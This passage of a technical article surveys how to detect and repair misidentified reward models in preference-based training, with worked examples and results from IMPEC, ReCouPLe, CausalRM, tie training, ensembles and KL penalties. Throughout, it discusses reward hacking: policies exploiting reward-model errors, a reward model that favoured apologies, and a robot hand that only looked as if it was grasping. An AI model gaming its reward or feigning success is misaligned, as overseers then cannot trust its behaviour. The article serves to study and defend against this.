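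With four models and independent errors, the average's error has a variance of 0.25σ² and the disagreement is 0.75σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.925σ² while the disagreement drops to 0.075σ², so the ensemble with the larger error shows a tenth of the disagreement. No analysis of the scores can correct for this, because a shared error of +1 on an answer produces the same scores as an answer that really is better by 1.

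Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges on school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a small language model. The average of the five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the judges did individually. It was right on 10 per cent of the 120 test problems. On another 27 per cent, it picked a wrong answer even though at least one of the 32 was correct. High disagreement is still a good reason to look at an answer more closely, but low disagreement is weak evidence that the answer is good.

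The policy's hidden states may also help reveal overoptimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The paper also compares the policy's hidden states across several groups of answers, each with eight overoptimised answers and eight normal ones, and finds clear differences between the two kinds. But the researchers had already sorted the answers, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden states could be used to detect overoptimisation in time.

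Outside evaluation has the strongest result. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping training runs early. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3 per cent of those exploiting their reward and also stopped 24.7 per cent of healthy runs. A rule based on outside evaluations stopped just 1.5 per cent of healthy runs, and 98.3 per cent of its alarms were correct. Such a rule works only if the evaluations measure what the reward model gets wrong, and OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update did not (section 5).

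People can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did to a degree. The evidence for spot checks by people is otherwise thin, because the gold-model experiments replaced people with a larger model. Arithmetic suggests that a few checks will probably catch a fault once it is common. In the spoon example at n = 16, someone who looks at five of the chosen attempts has a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one behind the head. At n = 4, the chance is 64 per cent. The person should look at the attempts that the reward model picked, since only 5 per cent of the policy's ordinary attempts show the fault.

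Spot checks fail when the policy has learned behaviour that only looks correct to the viewer. Gao and colleagues describe a robot hand from earlier work on human feedback that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. A second person watching the same video would probably make the same mistake, so the checker needs information that the original judges lacked, such as a second camera angle or touch-sensor readings.

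## Repairing a misidentified reward

A repair has to match the fault. Deleting irrelevant inputs helped the reaching arm in section 4 but not the feeding robot, whose reward model misused an input it needed. The table lists repairs for the main diagnoses from earlier sections.

| What the tests found | Possible repairs |
|---|---|
| Reward models that fit the data equally well disagree about situations the data leave out | New comparisons in those situations |
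| The score depends on a cue that the true reward ignores | Removing the input, adding pairs that differ only in the cue, or collecting reasons with the labels |
| The network lacks an input, or fails to work out a complicated one | Supplying it, like the "scratched" input in section 4 |
| Training takes the agent to places where the scores are unreliable | Combining several reward models, or keeping the agent near familiar behaviour |

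### Comparisons where the data are missing

In the spoon example from section 4, comparing −1 with +2, which is behind the head, separates the wrong reward x from the true reward −|x|, whereas pairs from in front of the mouth can't. The wrong reward has a loss of 3.05 on that comparison, while both rewards have a loss of 0.31 on a pair in front of the mouth, such as −1 and −2.

The new pairs also have to make up a large enough share of the training data. If they are one in a hundred, they barely change the average loss. If they are one in five, the wrong reward's average loss is 0.55 higher than the true reward's, and training is much more likely to correct the error.

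In a real task, an engineer may not know which comparisons are missing. Chen and colleagues propose a method called IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), which searches a pool of recorded trajectories for the most informative ones and puts them in order. Its reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which stores a range of plausible values for each weight, so the program can draw several versions of the network and see where they differ. IMPEC starts from a set of randomly chosen pairs and then repeats four steps:

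1. Train the reward model on all the labels so far.
2. Find the trajectory whose place in the ranking would tell the program most about the weights. This is one that the different versions of the network confidently put in different places.
3. Ask the judge to compare it with trajectories already in the ranking until its place is clear. Trajectories that the judge considers equally good share a place.
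4. Work out its label against every other trajectory in the ranking, and add these labels to the training data.

Each answer in step 3 can halve the number of possible places, so finding a place among 30 trajectories takes about five comparisons and produces 30 labels. The reward model's prediction can narrow the search further.

Chen and colleagues tested IMPEC on Confusing Minigrid, their set of grid worlds with misleading cues. Both methods in the table had the same limit on queries to the judge, and the returns are averages over five seeds. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if IMPEC were no better than the standard method.

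| Task | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |

IMPEC did better on every task, but the evidence on any single task is weak. Even the p-value of 0.01 is less convincing because it is the lowest of six. In the larger experiment with 25 runs, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with the standard method. When the program chose trajectories at random instead of by their expected information, 4 failed, and when it left out the labels from step 4, 3 failed. These counts are too close to show which part of the method matters most.

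On the lava task with a moving goal, IMPEC's training data contained fewer different trajectories than the standard method's (405 against 538) but more labelled pairs (791 against 594), so the gain apparently doesn't come from training on more trajectories.

IMPEC can rank only the trajectories already in the pool. If every recorded ride stops short of the station, asking about those rides won't reveal that overshooting is bad. IMPEC is also sensitive to wrong answers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. One wrong answer early in step 3 can put a trajectory in the wrong half of the ranking, and step 4 then turns that answer into many wrong labels. Their experiments kept such noise fairly low.

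### Why fresh comparisons can fail

In the 50-round experiment from section 2, Tien and colleagues added trajectories from an agent trained on the wrong reward, but the policy ended up performing poorly. Such an agent seems an ideal source of missing trajectories because it goes where the scores are too high. In each round, they labelled every pair among the ten new runs and every pairing of a new run with an original one. They then trained the existing reward model for 10 more epochs and the existing policy for 100 more iterations.

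They present this as a preliminary test and don't explain the failure, but their procedure suggests several possible causes. One is that ten runs of one policy are probably much alike, so a round may show the judge only one kind of mistake. In small test worlds, Freire and colleagues found that adding random actions to recorded runs helped with a similar problem.

The labels also don't show what was wrong with a run. If the judge rejects a run with a spinning arm, the reward model can lower that run's score by penalising speed at one joint, or an arm angle that happened to coincide with the spinning. The next policy may then spin the other joint. With eight irrelevant inputs, a network can fit the labels on the latest runs in many ways without learning the true reward.

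Another possible cause is that each round started from the faulty reward model. A network that already fits a large set of old pairs may need only a small adjustment to fit the new ones. Christiano and colleagues' loop, which worked on similar simulated robots, collected comparisons from the beginning, before the model could settle on a wrong reward. Refitting the network from random weights after each round would test this explanation.

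The learned reward may even have improved while the policy kept behaving as before. Low test error and poor true returns fit that explanation too. To rule it out, an engineer would have to score a good reference policy with the final reward model, as in section 9.

### Reasons as well as labels

When a cue and the relevant feature always occur together, more comparisons of the same kind can't separate them, but the judge can say which one mattered. Hwang and colleagues developed ReCouPLe to use the judge's stated reasons. They tested it on the two-cube tasks from section 4, in which the colour of the larger cube is the misleading cue.

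A language model whose weights stay fixed turns the task description and the judge's reason, such as "the cube is larger", into two lists of numbers, θ and ψ. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a list φ of the same length. The trajectory's return is φ·θ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

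part along the reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

remainder = φ − part along the reason

Multiplying each part by θ splits the return in the same way. The loss has three terms. The first is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, computed only from the part along the reason. The second penalises any difference between the two trajectories' remainders, so that the remainder can't explain the preference. The third keeps the part along the reason from making up the whole return.

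Suppose ψ is (1, 0), θ is (0.8, 0.6), the preferred trajectory is (2, 3) and the other is (1, 1). The returns are 3.4 and 1.4, so the preferred trajectory leads by 2.0. An ordinary reward model would predict the label with 88 per cent confidence, so training would change it little. But only 0.8 of the lead lies along the reason, which alone would give 69 per cent confidence. The other 1.2 comes from the remainder. ReCouPLe therefore increases the part of the lead along the reason and shrinks the rest.

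The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly after the researchers swapped the colours.

| Task | Standard, trained on one task | Standard, trained on all tasks | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking (two tasks) | 54.0 | 60.0 | 82.0 |
| Placing (two tasks) | 83.0 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Picking (four tasks) | 54.0 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| Pulling (four tasks) | 86.7 | 90.7 | 86.0 |
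| Picking from camera images (four tasks) | 16.7 | 53.3 | 96.0 |

The gains are large except on pulling, where the reasons didn't help. Removing the penalty on the remainder reduced average accuracy with swapped colours in the two-task experiment from 87.2 to 72.6 per cent. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the standard ones, most clearly in picking and pulling.

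Judges do not have to explain every choice. When they gave reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on picking was still 78.3 per cent. Adding more pairs also began to help once they came with reasons, and using 2,000 pairs per task raised accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

However, the reason alone may not be enough. If the larger cube is always red, the loss does not prevent the trainable network from encoding redness in the direction of "the cube is larger". In these experiments, all the tasks shared the same reason, but the larger cube was red in some and blue in others, so no single colour could explain the labels in every task. Training on several tasks without reasons helped much less, so the method seems to need both reasons and multiple tasks.

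The reasons were also always correct, because a program wrote them. A person may give a plausible reason that didn't decide their choice, and ReCouPLe would then push the reward towards the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues accept that real reasons may be noisy or expensive, and tested only in simulation.

### Splitting what a text model knows

An engineer can't delete length from a text the way they can delete joint speed from a robot's inputs. Yang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with a stock opening phrase described in section 5, instead try to separate relevant from irrelevant information inside the reward model. Their method, CausalRM, turns the language model's hidden state into two shorter lists of numbers, a "causal" one with 128 entries and a "non-causal" one with 512. Only the causal list affects the score.

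During training, the score has to predict the preference labels, and the two lists together have to contain enough information to rebuild the hidden state. Training also penalizes each list for the information it holds. A second small network, the adversary, learns to predict the labels from the non-causal list. Reversing the sign of its gradient trains the rest of the model to make those predictions fail.

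On pairs from unfamiliar mathematics problems, CausalRM's accuracy was 85.6 per cent, compared with 83.0 for a standard reward model. The policies trained on them differed more, with CausalRM's answering 89.6 per cent of the problems correctly and the standard model's 83.1. CausalRM's scores hardly varied with the length of the solution. When the training data contained the stock phrase, CausalRM ordered 70.6 per cent of the altered test pairs correctly, 1.7 points fewer than when it was trained on clean data, while the standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points.

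Some of the improvement in mathematics is possible without this method. A policy trained with GoalRM, an earlier method that doesn't split the hidden state, reached 88.5 per cent, although GoalRM's accuracy on the pairs was 82.2 per cent, slightly below the standard model's.

CausalRM's main advantage is that it doesn't need a list of suspected cues. But it treats anything that predicts the labels as relevant, including spurious features. In the altered data, the stock phrase is a good predictor, so the adversary's training should remove it from the non-causal list. It would then have to go into the causal list, where it affects the score. The penalty on information in the causal list might remove it, but could just as easily remove signs of quality.

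The results are therefore more convincing than the theory. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy on the altered pairs from 70.6 to 67.3 per cent, and removing both information penalties lowered it to 46.0, so these parts help in practice. Until there is a better explanation of why they help, an engineer shouldn't assume that the method will remove a different cue.

### Training on ties

If the engineer knows the cue, a more direct repair is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the cue. A coin toss decides which answer gets the "better" label. Averaged over both outcomes, the loss on a tie is

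loss = −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

and m is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when m is 0, so training on ties teaches the model that the cue is worth nothing.

Ties affect training more when the model scores the two options further apart. The gradient of this loss is ½ tanh(m/2), where m is the difference in scores. It is 0.38 when the scores differ by 2, 0.05 when they differ by 0.2, and zero when they are equal. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) therefore trains a model on the ordinary pairs first, uses it to score a pool of ties, and keeps those with the largest differences. It then trains a new model on the ordinary pairs and the chosen ties.

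The paper proves that this is the best choice that uses only the scores, but the proof relies on the strong assumptions that the model is a simple one with separate weights for relevant and spurious features and that the spurious differences are normally distributed. The result also covers only small changes.

The researchers then tried it on a 1-billion-parameter language model trained by direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model (section 4). In one task, the model recommends a hotel. Price, distance and star rating largely decide which hotel is better, but seven irrelevant details, such as lobby size, usually favour it too. To make a tie, a program copies those seven details from another hotel into the preferred one's description. In the other task, safe answers usually contain more emojis than unsafe ones, and the program makes a tie by deleting the emojis from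 a safe answer.

The test reversed both links. The model picked the better hotel 92.1 per cent of the time with 500 chosen ties and 74.6 per cent with 500 random ones. In the emoji task, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent. For hotels, 300 chosen ties worked better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrank as the number of ties approached the size of the pool, so choosing carefully mainly saves training time.

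All of this depends on an edit that changes the cue without changing anything of value. Deleting emojis is probably such an edit. Shortening an answer usually isn't, since it may remove something useful, and the model would then learn that the lost content had no value. Even in the hotel task, the age of the building is irrelevant only because the researchers defined quality that way. The paper leaves open how to construct reliable ties for ordinary preference data.

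### Combining several reward models

Sometimes the engineer knows only that the reward model is unreliable outside its data. An ensemble can then make the agent more cautious, depending on how the engineer combines the scores. Suppose three networks are trained on the spoon recordings, and two learn the reward x while the third learns the true reward −|x|. At +2 their scores are 2, 2 and −2. The average is 0.67, which is higher than the score of 0 at the mouth, so an agent trained on the average will still push the spoon behind the head. An agent trained on the lowest score will stop at the mouth, because the lowest score at +2 is −2.

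Taking the lowest score works here because one network happened to be right. If all three had learned x, the lowest score would also be x, so this repair can't correct a shared error either. Eisenstein and others reach a similar conclusion in a 2023 paper that Yang and colleagues cite, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

However, taking the ensemble's lowest score penalises unfamiliar behaviour that even one network rates poorly, including behaviour better than any in the data. T-REX agents beat their demonstrators because the learned reward kept rising beyond the best recorded play, and a very conservative ensemble could prevent this improvement.

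### Keeping the agent near the data

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and penalises the agent for unfamiliar behaviour. Tien and colleagues tried this on their robots, using the classifier from section 4 to estimate how far the agent had moved from the reward model's training data. They trained a policy on

learned reward − λ × estimated divergence

with λ set to 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. The penalty did not help, and the misidentification got worse. They blame the extra freedom that the classifier gave the agent.

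The classifier can fail in the same way as the reward model, because it was also fitted to limited data and the researchers didn't update it while the new policy trained. Suppose the arms move slowly in the original data and spin clockwise in the earlier policy's runs. The classifier may learn to treat clockwise speed as a sign of unfamiliar behaviour and anticlockwise speed as a sign of extremely familiar behaviour. The estimated divergence for an arm spinning anticlockwise would then be negative, and subtracting it would give the agent a bonus that grows with speed. Updating the classifier as the policy changes might fix such errors, but the reward would then keep shifting.

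The usual penalty in language-model training, for straying from a reference model, doesn't need a classifier, because the policy and the reference model both assign an exact probability to every piece of text. The penalty for an answer is

β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

where π is the policy's probability and π_ref the reference model's. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which is never negative. The policy may gain on a single answer but can't gain on average, so it has no equivalent of the anticlockwise bonus to find. Direct preference optimisation has the same kind of constraint built in, with β setting its strength, as *Selective Tie Learning* notes.

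The penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but does not correct it. In the spoon example from section 9, 5 per cent of the original policy's attempts end behind the head. The table shows the best policy for the learned reward x at several penalty strengths, calculated with the formula from section 4.

| β | Attempts that end behind the head | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5% | −2.05 |
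| 10 | 8% | −1.90 |
| 3 | 20% | −1.69 |
| 1 | 77% | −2.44 |

The policy hardly improves with a strong penalty and ends up worse than before training with a weak one. The best of these settings still puts a fifth of the attempts behind the head, and nobody could find it from the learned score, because that score keeps rising as β falls. The penalty also does little to prevent bad behaviour that the reference policy already shows fairly often, such as opening the wrong drawer in section 4.

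### Testing the repaired reward

A repaired reward model is a new model and may have new faults, so the earlier tests need repeating. It makes sense to run the quick ones first:

1. *The original held-out pairs.* A large drop suggests that the repair has removed something useful. A small one can be a good sign, because the cue used to help predict these labels. In a simulation in *Selective Tie Learning*, adding all the ties lowered this accuracy from 86.0 to 84.2 per cent but raised accuracy from 71.0 to 81.1 per cent when the spurious features carried no information.
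2. *The test that found the fault, with new examples.* Pairs used for the repair can't also test it.
3. *Tests for other faults.* A model that no longer relies on length may rely more on formatting.
4. *A trial optimisation with several seeds.* This is the slowest test but the only one that shows what an agent does with the new reward.

If the model's error is relying on a cue, the second test should include pairs in which the cue favours the worse answer and pairs in which it is uninformative. Without the uninformative pairs, a repair that just reverses the error can pass. In the emoji task, a model that always chose the answer with fewer emojis would be right 97.5 per cent of the time on the first kind of pair but only 50 per cent on the second.

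The best repair may depend on the setting. Hwang and colleagues also tried a looser version of ReCouPLe, which lets the remainders differ as long as the part along the reason differs more. In the two-task cube experiment, it did worse than the strict version on picking, at 63.3 against 82.0 per cent. But when the misleading cue was the background colour and the judge's reasons varied, the looser version did better on both tasks, at 79.3 against 71.3 per cent on one and 90.0 against 76.0 per cent on the other.

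InfoRM, the method from section 5 that tries to discard irrelevant information, shows why the trial optimisation has to come before full training. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it resisted the stock phrase better than a standard reward model, putting 66.8 per cent of the altered pairs in the right order against 59.2 per cent. But the policy trained with InfoRM collapsed in mathematics. A person reading a few dozen of its solutions would have noticed that many broke off early or lacked the boxed final answer that the checking program looks for.
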